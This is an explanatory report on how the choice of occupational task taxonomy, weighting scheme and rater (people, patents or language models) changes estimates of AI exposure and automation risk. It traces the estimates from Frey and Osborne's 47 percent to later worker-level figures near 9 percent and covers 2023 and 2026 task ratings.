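# How the choice of occupational task taxonomy shapes forecasts of AI automation

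## What a task taxonomy is and how it yields an exposure score

A task taxonomy is a standard scheme that divides occupations into named parts, so that people can describe and compare jobs in common terms. Economists and AI researchers use such schemes to estimate how much of the work in an economy AI could affect. They judge whether AI could do or speed up each part of an occupation, then combine the judgements into one figure, called the occupation's exposure. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) lists the OECD, the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum among the organisations that rely on these figures. Researchers who start from different lists of parts, or combine the parts differently, can reach very different figures for the same occupation, and these differences carry over into forecasts of jobs or growth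 that use the figures.

### From jobs to tasks

Growth models from the 1950s on treated labour as a single input alongside capital. They could show technology raising output, but not why a new machine helps some workers and replaces others. Economists later split workers into high-skilled and low-skilled groups, and could then describe how computers raised the pay of educated workers relative to the rest. But according to *AI and jobs*, a literature review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), these models still assumed that machines could always replace a given kind of worker equally easily. In practice that depends on how a firm divides up the work, which changes over time. Bank tellers moved from handling cash to customer service, and radiologists from reading films to planning interventions, while their job titles stayed the same. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that technology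 has also dramatically changed the tasks of secretaries and software engineers without fully automating either occupation.

Attempts to measure work by its tasks largely begin with Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They wanted to explain why firms and industries that adopted computers also came to employ more college graduates. Other economists had called this pattern "skill-biased technical change", but Autor and colleagues pointed out that the name labels the correlation without explaining its cause. They proposed to start from what computers do, by treating a job as a series of tasks, "such as moving an object, performing a calculation, communicating a piece of information", and asking which of these a computer can perform.

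Autor and colleagues concluded that the computers of the time could do routine tasks, meaning those that a machine can do by following explicit programmed rules, such as monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. They classed driving through city traffic and deciphering the handwriting on a cheque as nonroutine because most adults do them easily but nobody could write down the rules. They quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell." Current AI systems learn from examples and so do not need anyone to write the rules, which is why del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider the distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks too weak a guide to generative AI. Researchers still use the same method of splitting a job into tasks and then asking which of them a machine can do.

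Splitting jobs into tasks also reveals changes that counts of job titles miss. Autor and colleagues combined the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a US government catalogue of jobs, with census and household survey records for 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, American workers spent less of their effort on routine tasks and more on nonroutine analysis and dealing with people, and the change was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. The researchers estimate that this shift explains 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations whose titles stayed the same.

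Later economists built the idea into formal models of production, in which a firm compares the cost of using a worker or a machine for each task and picks the cheaper. As machines improve or fall in price, they take over more tasks. Many versions also assume that the firm needs every task done. Welding a car's chassis, for example, is no substitute for fitting its brakes. A worker can therefore lose several tasks to machines and still be needed for the others. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues list as weaknesses that the basic models compare the economy before and after a change but skip the transition, and that they assume workers who lose tasks move smoothly to other work. Researchers also struggle to identify and measure tasks, since the tasks change along with the technology.

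### The layers of O*NET

To apply the method to a whole economy, a researcher needs a list of tasks for every occupation. Most researchers take it from the Occupational Information Network, or O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that replaced the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 core studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 used O*NET data.

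O*NET describes each occupation at several levels of detail and from several angles. The count of task statements below is for release 30.2 (February 2026).

| Layer | Entries | What one entry describes | Who or what supplies the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task statements | 18,796 | A piece of work in one occupation | Workers or occupation experts rate them |
| Detailed work activities | 2,087 | A kind of work that several occupations may share | Links from the task statements |
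| Intermediate work activities | 332 | A broader group of detailed activities | Grouping of the detailed activities |
| Generalized work activities | 41 | The broadest kinds of work, the same list for all occupations | Workers or occupation experts rate them |
| Abilities | 52 | A lasting capacity of the worker, such as oral comprehension | Trained analysts rate them |
| Skills | 35 | A capacity such as active listening or negotiation | Trained analysts rate them |
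| Work context | 57 | A condition of work, such as how often people talk face to face | Workers or occupation experts rate them |

The 18,796 task statements cover 923 occupations, about 20 each. O*NET lists 1,016 occupations but supplies task statements only for the 923 on which it collects data. The number of statements changes slightly between releases, and the current release, 31.0, has 18,838.

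In O*NET's *Task Statements* file, each statement belongs to exactly one occupation, so researchers often speak of "occupation-task pairs". Work activities are shared across occupations, so a researcher can rate the 2,087 detailed activities, about a ninth of the number of task statements, and apply each rating wherever the activity occurs. Abilities and skills describe what a worker needs to do the job. A researcher who uses them has to infer, for example, how progress in speech recognition relates to oral comprehension, and then how that relates to the work of a nurse or a dispatcher.

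O*NET also classifies most task statements as core or supplemental. A statement is core if at least 67 percent of respondents call it relevant to their job and its average importance is 3.0 or higher. The other rated statements are supplemental. Some researchers give core tasks more weight when they add up the scores.

Task ratings come mostly from workers. O*NET draws a random sample of businesses likely to employ people in the occupation, then a random sample of those employees. It surveys at most 20 people in one business, and at most eight in any one occupation there. Each person receives one of three questionnaires, on work activities, work context or knowledge, and all three include the same questions about tasks. O*NET publishes the results once it has at least 15 valid questionnaires of each kind, so the task ratings for an occupation surveyed this way come from about 45 people or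 more. Where workers are hard to find, O*NET surveys occupation experts, who must have worked in the occupation for at least a year and have five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor.

O*NET relies on trained analysts to rate abilities and skills. In *O*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Abilities*, Burgoyne and Reeder (2025) explain that workers know their daily duties best, but analysts better understand what a term such as "inductive reasoning" covers, and some workers may inflate ratings to influence decisions about pay or training. Eight analysts rate how important each of the 52 abilities is for an occupation and what level of it the job requires. Their median reliability is 0.98, above the target of 0.80. This shows that the analysts, who work from written information about the occupation, rate consistently, but it is weaker evidence that their ratings are accurate.

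With 15 to 25 respondents, the typical average on one of O*NET's five-point scales has a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.6 points, which can put a task of middling importance on the wrong side of the 3.0 cutoff. The U.S. Department of Labor collects data on about 200 occupations a year, so some profiles are always older than others. Response rates have also been falling, and O*NET (2024) enlarged its samples of businesses and made more use of experts to compensate. It has also begun to use language models. Putka, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Hybrid Artificial Intelligence-Expert Method to Develop Work Style Ratings*, combined them with expert judgement to rate the personal work styles that 891 occupations call for.

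Occupational task taxonomies were built to help job seekers, career counsellors, schools, employers and public employment agencies tell one occupation from another, not to forecast AI automation. According to O*NET's description of its survey method, its estimates may miss subtle differences between jobs in different industries. O*NET also gives a paralegal in a two-person office the same profile as one in a firm of a thousand lawyers.

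### From parts to a score

Putka and colleagues describe the usual path from a taxonomy to an estimate. Researchers decide what they mean by AI, either by listing what it can do or by looking at what people use it for. They choose the kind of effect that interests them, rate the parts of work for that effect, and combine the ratings by occupation. The last step nearly always takes the same form:

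E = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

E is the exposure of an occupation with n parts. Each s is the score of one part, commonly between 0 (AI makes no real difference) and 1 (it makes a large one). Each w is the weight of that part, and the weights add up to 1. If all parts count equally, every weight is 1/n and the formula gives a simple average. Mouchel and colleagues rejected the simple average because it treats a task that fills the day like one that comes up now and then. They instead weighted each task by its share of working time, using estimates based on workers' answers about how often they do each task.

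Exposure scores depend on how exposure is defined. Mouchel and colleagues call a task exposed if access to a current AI system could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. A task can meet that test whether AI does all of it or only helps, so exposure is broader than automation, in which AI does the task in place of a person. Felten and colleagues state explicitly that their 2021 exposure measure does not predict whether AI will replace workers or assist them.

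Adoption, by contrast, means that people actually use AI for the task at work. Mouchel and colleagues compared their scores with a measure of work done through Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which was above zero for only 7.6 percent of tasks. They treat the zeros with caution, because AI may be unsuited to such a task, but people may also be slow to adopt it or may use another company's product.

Job loss is even harder to infer from an exposure score. A firm that adopts AI may need fewer people for the same output, but if its prices fall and customers buy much more, it may end up hiring. New technology also creates new tasks. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues object to reading exposure scores as predictions because the scores measure whether AI could feasibly do a task and leave out most of the economic, legal and social factors that determine whether and how fast firms will use it.

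### A worked example

A hypothetical paralegal works 40 hours a week, preparing documents and supporting the lawyers in a law firm. In this example, the official list for the occupation has four tasks and omits the time the paralegal spends coordinating lawyers, clients and court dates.

| Work | Hours a week | On the official list | Exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising documents | 10 | Yes | 1 |
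| Drafting filings | 8 | Yes | 1 |
| Searching the firm's database | 6 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Filing papers in person | 4 | Yes | 0 |
| Coordinating lawyers, clients and court dates | 12 | No | None |

Searching the database scores 0.5 because AI could speed it up only after someone connected the AI to the firm's own systems. If the four tasks are weighted equally, the occupation's exposure is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.625. This score indicates where AI could apply, not that the firm will automate 62.5 percent of the job or dismiss that share of its paralegals.

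The exposure score depends on five choices that a researcher could have made differently, including the unit, the rater and the weights. The example scores task statements, but if it scored abilities, the question would be whether AI has written comprehension. A paralegal, an AI engineer and a language model might each rate the database search differently. The tasks are weighted equally, so four hours of carrying papers to the courthouse count as much as ten hours of summarising. Weighting by hours would give a different score.

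The calculation further assumes that the tasks are separable, meaning that the firm can give one task to AI without changing the others. That may not hold here, because a paralegal who drafts the filings learns the case while doing so and draws on that knowledge when a client calls. The calculation also assumes that the task list is complete. The list omits 12 hours of coordination, or 30 percent of the week, so the score would be 0.625 whether AI could do all of that work or none of it.

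## Rating whole occupations, and why 47 percent became 9 percent

A researcher can also judge each occupation as a whole instead of adding up its tasks. Frey and Osborne (2013) did this for the United States in *The Future of Employment* and estimated that 47 percent of employment was at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Three years later, economists who started from the same expert judgements put the American figure at 9 percent. Both estimates predate generative AI and are now of historical interest, but the gap between them shows how much the method can affect the result.

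### How 70 labels became 702 scores

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies technology and work at Oxford, and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne started from Autor and colleagues' distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks. They argued that computers were no longer limited to routine tasks and, given enough data, could do almost any task outside three "engineering bottlenecks": perceiving and handling objects in cluttered surroundings, creative work, and work that needs social intelligence.

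Frey and Osborne merged the 903 occupations in the 2010 version of O*NET into 702 to match government employment figures. With a group of machine learning researchers, they then read the task lists and job descriptions of 70 occupations, choosing those they felt most confident about labelling. For each, they asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the job's tasks if enough data were available. They labelled an occupation 1 if they considered every task automatable and 0 otherwise.

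To score the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne picked nine O*NET variables to represent the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represent perception and manipulation. Originality and fine arts represent creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others represent social intelligence. Most of these ratings describe the level a job demands. The manual dexterity scale, for example, runs from screwing in a light bulb, through packing oranges, to performing open-heart surgery. The labels are therefore based on task statements, but the scores for most occupations are based on what the work demands of a person. None of the nine variables directly measures how much a worker has to coordinate with colleagues, though negotiation comes close.

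A statistical model converts the nine ratings into a single number f, and f into a probability that the occupation is automatable:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

The probability is one half when f is 0 and reaches 0.7 when f is about 0.85. Frey and Osborne estimated f with a Gaussian process, which gives similar scores to occupations with similar ratings and does not assume a linear relationship. They tested the model by fitting it to a random half of the 70 labelled occupations and predicting the labels of the other half, and repeated this 100 times. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, it scored 0.894, against 0.827 for a simpler linear model. This shows that the nine variables can reproduce the team's labels, but it is no evidence that the labels were right.

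Finally, Frey and Osborne called a probability above 0.7 high risk and one below 0.3 low risk. This put 47 percent of employment at high risk, 19 percent at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk. The high-risk group included most workers in transport, office support and production, as well as paralegals, but not lawyers. Dexterity gave little protection, since high-risk occupations averaged 36 on manual dexterity and low-risk ones 22. Creative and social demands separated the groups more clearly. On originality, for example, high-risk occupations averaged 32 and low-risk ones 51.

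Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate. They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance. They also acknowledged that a probability of full automation misses cases where a machine takes over some tasks and frees the worker for others.

### From occupations to individual workers

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that this approach treats everyone with the same job title as doing the same work. They used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which asks individual workers how often they do things such as cooperating with colleagues, advising people or working with their hands.

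Arntz and colleagues gave each American respondent the Frey and Osborne score for that person's occupation, then used a regression to estimate how the score varied with the worker's tasks, education, income and other characteristics. The survey recorded occupations only in broad groups, so each worker matched several of the 702 scores. They started by entering each worker once for each possible score, with equal weights that added up to 1. They then ran the regression, shifted weight towards the copies whose scores were closest to its prediction, and repeated this until the weights settled. The final equation gives every worker a separate probability, and they applied it to workers in 20 other countries.

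Only 9 percent of American workers had a 70 percent or higher probability of automation. The average for all 21 countries was also 9 percent, ranging from 6 percent in Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Germany and Austria. In some occupations that Frey and Osborne rated as highly automatable, most workers do group work or deal with people face to face. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent chance of automation, but only 24 percent of these clerks do neither. They gave retail salespeople a 92 percent chance, but only 4 percent do neither.

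Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, also scored individual workers but used finer occupational categories and survey questions that correspond to the original bottlenecks. As Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023) explain in *The future of employment revisited*, Nedelkoska and Quintini estimated the equation on the Canadian part of the survey, which records occupations in much more detail, so they could match workers to the 70 labelled occupations more exactly. Their estimate was 14 percent across 32 countries and 10 percent for the United States.

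### Why the share fell so far

In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017) report that Frey and Osborne's occupation-based approach yields 38 percent in their comparison. The drop from 47 to 38 percent is unrelated to how tasks vary between workers and presumably reflects the different dataset and its coarser occupational groups, so the drop that still needs explaining is from 38 to 9 percent.

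The researchers' own explanation is that people with the same job title do different work. Arnold, Arntz and colleagues (2018) suggest in *No need for automation angst but automation policies* that workers specialise in niches that machines cannot fill, and that a description of the typical worker misses these niches. If so, few jobs consist only of automatable tasks.

The cut-off magnifies the effect. Suppose five bookkeepers share an occupational score of 0.72, so all five are above the 0.70 cut-off and count as high risk. If a worker-level model gives one of them 0.84 and the other four 0.69, the average is still 0.72, but the high-risk share falls from 100 percent to 20 percent. Nedelkoska and Quintini rate 14 percent of jobs as high risk. A press summary that beSpacific reposted puts a further 32 percent of jobs between 50 and 70 percent, so a cut-off of 50 percent would have raised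 the high-risk share to 46 percent.

Differences between workers do not always lower the count, however. If the bookkeepers' shared score were 0.65, none would be at high risk, and giving them different scores could only push some of them above the high-risk threshold. For the total to fall as far as it did, scores also had to move towards the middle. Regression tends to have this effect because its predictions vary less than the scores it is fitted to, unless the workers' characteristics explain those scores completely. In Arntz and colleagues' results, the two peaks near 0 and 1 in Frey and Osborne's scores moved towards less extreme values.

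Lorenz and colleagues tested how much each factor matters. They asked 35 Austrian researchers and industry experts whether technology would replace the typical tasks of roughly 100 common occupations to a significant degree within ten years, then coded the answers in two ways. The yes/no version included only the 45 occupations on which at least three quarters of the experts agreed, labelled 1 for yes or 0 for no. The averaged version used the share of experts who said yes. General office clerks, for whom 75 percent said yes, count as 1 in the yes/no version and 0.75 in the averaged one. Secretaries, at 61 percent, drop out of the yes/no version.

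Lorenz and colleagues found 45 percent of Austrian workers at high risk when they used yes/no labels and 12 percent when they used averaged labels. Both versions allowed for differences between workers in the same occupation. When they kept the averaged labels but gave everyone in an occupation the same typical tasks, the figure was 20 percent. In their data, then, the treatment of expert disagreement changed the result by 33 points and differences between workers changed it by 8. The split may differ for the American figures, but Frey and Osborne also used yes/no labels, and only for occupations they felt sure about.

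| Estimate | Who gets a score | Starting labels | Share at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, US | Occupations | Yes/no | 47% |
| Arntz and colleagues, US | Occupations | Frey and Osborne's scores | 38% |
| Arntz and colleagues, US | Individual workers | Frey and Osborne's scores | 9% |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini, 32 countries | Individual workers | Frey and Osborne's labels | 14% |
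| Lorenz and colleagues, Austria | Individual workers | Yes/no | 45% |
| Lorenz and colleagues, Austria | Typical worker in each occupation | Averaged | 20% |
| Lorenz and colleagues, Austria | Individual workers | Averaged | 12% |

Lorenz and colleagues consider the lower shares more plausible, partly because the averaged version predicted expert opinion better on data they had held back (a correlation of 0.68, against slightly above 0.6). This test compared predictions with opinions, not with actual events. The ranking of broad occupational groups hardly changed between the two versions, with clerks at the top and professionals near the bottom. The method affected how many jobs were rated at risk far more than which jobs were.

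### Weaknesses the correction shares or adds

Arntz and colleagues changed the unit of analysis but kept Frey and Osborne's judgements. Their regression predicts the 2013 scores, so if Frey and Osborne misjudged an occupation, the error carries over to the scores of workers who do similar work. Epoch AI likewise notes that studies of this kind still depend on researchers' guesses about what machines could, in theory, fully automate.

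The correction also relies on what workers report about their jobs today, which is weak evidence of which tasks need a person. A bookkeeper who talks to colleagues every day may be chasing receipts that software could request. The regression includes gender and income alongside tasks, so two people who do identical work can get different automation probabilities.

The evidence that dealing with people protects a job from automation is mixed. Arntz and colleagues found that cooperating with other employees lowers the probability of automation and exchanging information raises it, though most coordination involves both. Lorenz and colleagues used similar survey questions in their own models of German workers and could not distinguish either effect from zero.

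The most important assumption is about partial automation. The headline figure counts a worker with a 60 percent probability of automation as safe. But if software takes over half the work of ten clerks, the firm might give all ten new duties or keep only five. Arntz and colleagues expect firms mostly to reassign workers, because earlier computerisation changed the mix of tasks within occupations more than it eliminated occupations.

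In their 2023 reappraisal, *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne reject judging a job by the fraction of its tasks that machines can do. They point out that the lamplighter's job disappeared even though nobody built a robot that could carry a ladder and climb lampposts. Engineers often automate work by reorganising it so that the difficult tasks are no longer necessary. By that argument, counting hard-to-automate tasks can make a job look safer than it is. The argument does not support their earlier estimate of 47 percent, however, because in 2013 they too asked whether machines could do every task.

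### How the estimates have fared

None of these researchers forecast job losses, so employment figures can test their estimates only indirectly. Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, followed 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew in all of them and, according to the OECD's policy brief on the study, grew more in countries that had faced higher risk. Within countries, employment grew by 6 percent in high-risk jobs and 18 percent in low-risk jobs. These results fit the ranking of occupations reasonably well, but they don't support the idea that a large high-risk share leads to falling employment. Other forces, such as trade and rising education, could also have slowed growth in the high-risk jobs.

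Frank, Yang and Frenette of Statistics Canada found that Canadian occupations shifted only gradually between 1987 and 2018, and that the AI of the time did not speed up the change. Both datasets end before generative AI was widely used. Frey and Osborne's loose horizon of a decade or two runs until about 2033.

Frey and Osborne's list of safe occupations has held up less well than their ranking did up to 2019. In 2013 they rated journalists, scientists, software engineers and art directors as low risk because the work requires creativity or social intelligence. By 2023 they described AI that wrote essays and code, generated images and negotiated prices with suppliers for Walmart. Even so, they expected in-person relationships, radical originality and unstructured physical work to remain bottlenecks "without major leaps". They also suggested that language models might be close to their limits,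 but models have since gone far beyond those of 2023. According to Epoch AI, managers and professionals score as more exposed on later measures built around AI than on traditional measures of automation.

Arntz and her co-authors have also warned against reading their lower figure as a forecast. In 2018 Arnold and colleagues wrote that about one job in ten still seemed automatable, but that expecting an equal rise in unemployment would be "much too simplistic a conclusion". They cited a German survey from early 2016 in which about half of companies used the newest digital technologies, but production facilities using them made up on average only 5 percent of all firm assets, and office and communications equipment using them only 8 percent.

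## Rating the task statements in O*NET

Researchers can also rate each O*NET task statement separately and then add up the ratings for each occupation. They must decide whether AI could do or speed up the task each statement describes. One economist did this by comparing the statements with patents. Most later researchers have asked people or AI models to judge.

### Matching tasks to patents

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, Webb (2019) measured how much the wording of task statements overlaps with that of patents. Webb reduced both to verb-noun pairs. For example, a patent for "diagnosing disease" would yield the pair "diagnose, disease", and a task statement containing the same pair would count as exposed to the patented technology. Webb drew 8,000 pairs from 16,400 patents, according to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*.

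This method does not depend on anyone's opinion of what AI can do, and Webb could test it on older technologies. Employment and wages later fell in occupations that scored as highly exposed to software and industrial robots. But a match shows only that someone patented something with a similar description. The invention may not work, or may cover only a small part of the task. The method can also miss a match when a patent and a task statement describe the same work in different words.

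### Halving the time a task takes

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania asked whether access to a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half at equal quality. They counted quality as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. They call the 50 percent threshold somewhat arbitrary, and chose it because raters could apply it easily. They set it fairly high because they expected actual savings to be smaller than the estimates.

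Raters had to imagine a worker of average expertise with a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful language model. They were to assume that the model could take in at most 2,000 words and had no information about the past year unless the worker supplied it. They then put each task into one of four classes.

| Class | When it applies | Example from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | The model cannot halve the time at equal quality, or the task needs a lot of human interaction | Repairing products or equipment after an inspection |
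| E1, direct exposure | The model alone can halve the time | Translating text |
| E2, exposure through added software | The model alone may not halve the time, but software built on it could | Negotiating purchases or contracts |
| E3, exposure through images | The model could save significant time if it could also view and create images | Reading text from PDFs |

For E2, the instructions required only that it be "easy to imagine" the software, so a rater could choose it for a tool that nobody had built. Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2 in their analysis and calculated three scores for each occupation. If a is the share of its tasks in E1 and b the share in E2 or E3, the scores are:

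α = a

β = a + 0.5b

ζ = a + b

"GPTs are GPTs" treats α as a lower bound and ζ as an upper bound. In β, an E2 task counts half as much as an E1 task because firms would have to invest in further tools before they could save time on it. The hypothetical paralegal at the start of this report has two tasks in E1, one in E2 and one in E0, which gives an α of 0.5, a β of 0.625 and a ζ of 0.75.

Those figures weight every task equally, but in their main scores Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. If filing papers in person were the paralegal's only supplemental task, β would rise to (2 + 2 + 1 + 0) / 7, or about 0.71.

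### What the 2023 ratings showed

The best-known results use β. About 80 percent of American workers are in occupations where at least 10 percent of tasks are exposed, and about 19 percent are in occupations where at least half are. These shares of tasks are weighted, because β counts an E2 task as half a task. An occupation reaches a β of 0.5 if half its tasks are in E1 and the rest in E0, or if all its tasks are in E2 and a language model alone could not halve the time any of them takes.

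| Score | Average occupation, human ratings | Average occupation, GPT-4 ratings | Workers in occupations at least half exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.14 | 0.14 | 3% |
| β | 0.30 | 0.34 | 19% |
| ζ | 0.46 | 0.55 | 49% |

The share of workers in the last column is 16 times as high under ζ as under α, although both scores come from the same labels. The version of *GPTs are GPTs* published in *Science* in 2024 has a similar gap, from 1.8 percent of jobs to just over 46 percent.

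Exposure generally increased with pay and education. The average exposure score (β) from human raters was 0.06 for occupations that need little or no preparation and 0.47 for those that usually need a bachelor's degree. In 34 occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and roof bolters, neither the human raters nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when firms would adopt the technology or whether it would assist or replace workers.

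The human-rated β scores have little in common with Webb's patent-based scores. After controlling for other measures and pay, a rise of 50 percentile points in an occupation's AI patent score is associated with a rise of only about 0.03 in β. The same rise in its robot patent score is associated with a fall of about 0.19, as one would expect if language models mostly affect desk work.

### People and GPT-4 as raters

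Eloundou and colleagues collected two sets of ratings, one from humans and one from GPT-4. For the human set, the researchers labelled the work activities that clearly required physical effort or dexterity. Contractors who had previously reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled the other activities and some of the task statements. The researchers then applied the activity labels to the tasks, so much of the human data comes from ratings of activities rather than task statements. GPT-4 labelled every task statement, paired with its occupation.

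The average α is 0.14 in both the human and GPT-4 labels, but the two sets often disagree about which tasks are exposed. They agree on whether a task belongs in E1 for 80.8 percent of tasks, compared with about 75 percent if each had chosen its roughly 15 percent of tasks at random. The correlation between the two sets is only 0.22 for α, but 0.59 for β and 0.65 for ζ. People and GPT-4 therefore agreed much more on which tasks AI might eventually speed up than on which ones a chatbot could already speed up.

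A slight change to the instructions also affected GPT-4's labels, which then matched its earlier ones on only 76 percent of tasks under the β scoring. Eloundou and colleagues had also adjusted the instructions to bring GPT-4's labels closer to a set of human labels, so the two sets are not fully independent. They warn that their human raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, and may have misjudged unfamiliar work.

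These ratings describe the AI systems of 2023, but researchers still use them. Mouchel and colleagues point to employment studies from 2026 that rely on them, including one from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Anthropic also uses them to filter its measure of the work people do with Claude. If the 2023 ratings put a task in E0, it counts as zero in that measure, no matter how often people use Claude for it.

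### Rating the same tasks again in 2026

Mouchel and colleagues rated all 18,796 task statements with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They kept the halving test and the four classes but updated the assumed technology to a chatbot that can browse the web, work in ordinary office software and log in to the worker's accounts. A task goes into E2 only if halving the time it takes would require more than that, such as direct access to a company's internal databases.

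Each model rated every task twice. In one run, it saw the task, the occupation and its description, and the related work activities. In the other, it also saw up to five passages from news articles and research abstracts and six O*NET survey results about conditions in the occupation, such as how often people talk face to face. In that run, it also had to split the task into two to five steps and base its label on the steps that take up most of the worker's time.

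With this context, the new models placed only 12 to 24 percent of tasks in the middle classes, E2 and E3, compared with 41.4 percent in the 2023 ratings. But six of the seven placed more tasks in E1 than the 13.5 percent in the 2023 ratings. The new models therefore gave much lower ratings to AI that depends on software someone would still have to build, but did not rate AI as less capable overall.

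Mouchel and colleagues combined the seven ratings in a simple average and in a second version, which weights the models to match the record of what people do with Claude as closely as possible. That record is zero for most tasks, so the fitting favours models that give low scores. Qwen3 got about half the weight, and two models got none.

Context and weighting both affected the number of exposed workers. Under the 2023 ratings, 36.2 million American workers were in occupations with an exposure score above 0.5. The simple average gives 69.0 million without context and 39.0 million with it. The fitted version gives 49.9 million without context and 30.1 million with it.

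In the fitted version with context, scores fell for court reporters (from 0.96 to 0.21) and general pediatricians (0.48 to 0.05), and rose for paralegals (0.53 to 0.86) and market research analysts (0.50 to 0.89). The lower scores mostly went to work that involves physical presence or live interaction, and the higher ones to work with documents and data. Among lawyers' tasks, for instance, presenting cases to judges and juries moved from E2 to E0, and preparing legal briefs moved from E2 to E1.

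Mouchel and colleagues changed the instructions, the models and the information the models received, so their comparison with the 2023 ratings cannot separate the effects of these changes. The fall for court reporters therefore does not mean that AI became worse at transcription between 2023 and 2026. The revisions also shifted exposure towards better-paid workers. Among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, the share in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 4.7 to 0.5 percent, while among the highest-paid fifth it rose from 34.2 to 38.4 percent.

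There is some evidence that the new ratings better predict which tasks people do with Claude. Given a random task that people do with Claude and a random task that they do not, the 2023 ratings score the first higher about 77 percent of the time (counting a tie as half), and the new ratings do so 79 to 82 percent of the time. Part of this gain comes from the finer scale, because an average of seven ratings produces fewer ties. But among tasks that the 2023 ratings placed in E1, E2 or E3, those ratings did little better than chance, at 54 percent, compared with 64 to 67 percent for the new ones. This advantage shrinks but remains when the researchers round the new scores to the old three levels.

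Nobody with experience in the occupations has checked the new labels. The seven models are fairly small, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge that they may therefore underestimate what larger systems can do.

### The credit for tools not yet built

The weight of 0.5 on E2 tasks in β is a convention rather than a measured value. Mouchel and colleagues call this weight δ and recalculated the number of workers in occupations with exposure scores above 0.5 for five values of δ. Only direct exposure counts when δ is 0, while exposure through a tool that has yet to be built counts as much as exposure to an existing chatbot when δ is 1.

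| Credit for E2 and E3 tasks (δ) | 2023 ratings | New ratings, simple average | New ratings, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

Both new columns include the added context. Under the new ratings, more workers are exposed than under the old ones if unbuilt tools get no credit, but far fewer are exposed if those tools get full credit. The 2023 count rises more than thirteenfold between the top and bottom rows because so many of the old labels are E2.

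The 2023 count more than triples when δ rises from 0.25 to 0.5, partly because the cut-off is 0.5. An occupation's score is a + δb, so one with every task in E2 scores exactly δ. When δ is 0.5, replacing a single E2 task with an E1 task puts that occupation above the cut-off. When δ is 0.25, E1 tasks have to make up more than a third of the work, even if all the other tasks are in E2.

The choice of δ also affects which occupations rank highest. The rank correlation between the 2023 scores and the new fitted scores is 0.92 when δ is 0.5 but only 0.54 when it is 0.

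Mouchel and colleagues argue that data cannot determine the right value, because it depends on what the index is for. An agency planning training for the next decade has much more reason to count tools that firms could plausibly build than an economist explaining this year's hiring does.

Later events can still show how well raters imagined the future. The 2023 instructions placed software that summarises documents longer than 2,000 words or looks up current facts online under E2, and ordinary chatbots now do both. Of the tasks the old ratings placed in E2, the new fitted ratings moved 18 percent to E1, left 41 percent in the middle and moved 41 percent to E0. The tasks that moved to E0 include inspecting building sites, for which the researchers found no working tool in their collection of news and research.

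### What a rater can learn from one sentence

A task statement describes an action and usually its object, as in "Explain fluid or tissue collection procedures to patients." A rater can tell from this that the work is talking, and from the occupation, phlebotomist, that it happens where staff draw blood. The 2023 ratings put this task in E1, presumably because a language model explains things well. The new ratings put it in E0 because the worker has to be with the patient.

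Raters who see less than the full statement can easily mistake the setting. O*NET links the work activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" both to gambling cage workers, who cash cheques for customers, and to online merchants, who email confirmations. Most of the 2023 human raters did not know which occupations an activity belonged to. The survey results that Mouchel and colleagues added only partly help. They describe the whole occupation, so a chiropractor's record-keeping gets the same figure for face-to-face contact as advising patients.

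Task statements also rarely specify who is responsible for the result. The 2023 instructions put an allergist's prescribing in E2 because a model could suggest diagnoses and draft prescriptions, but a person still had to make the final decision. This mixes how much time AI could save with whether a person must remain responsible.

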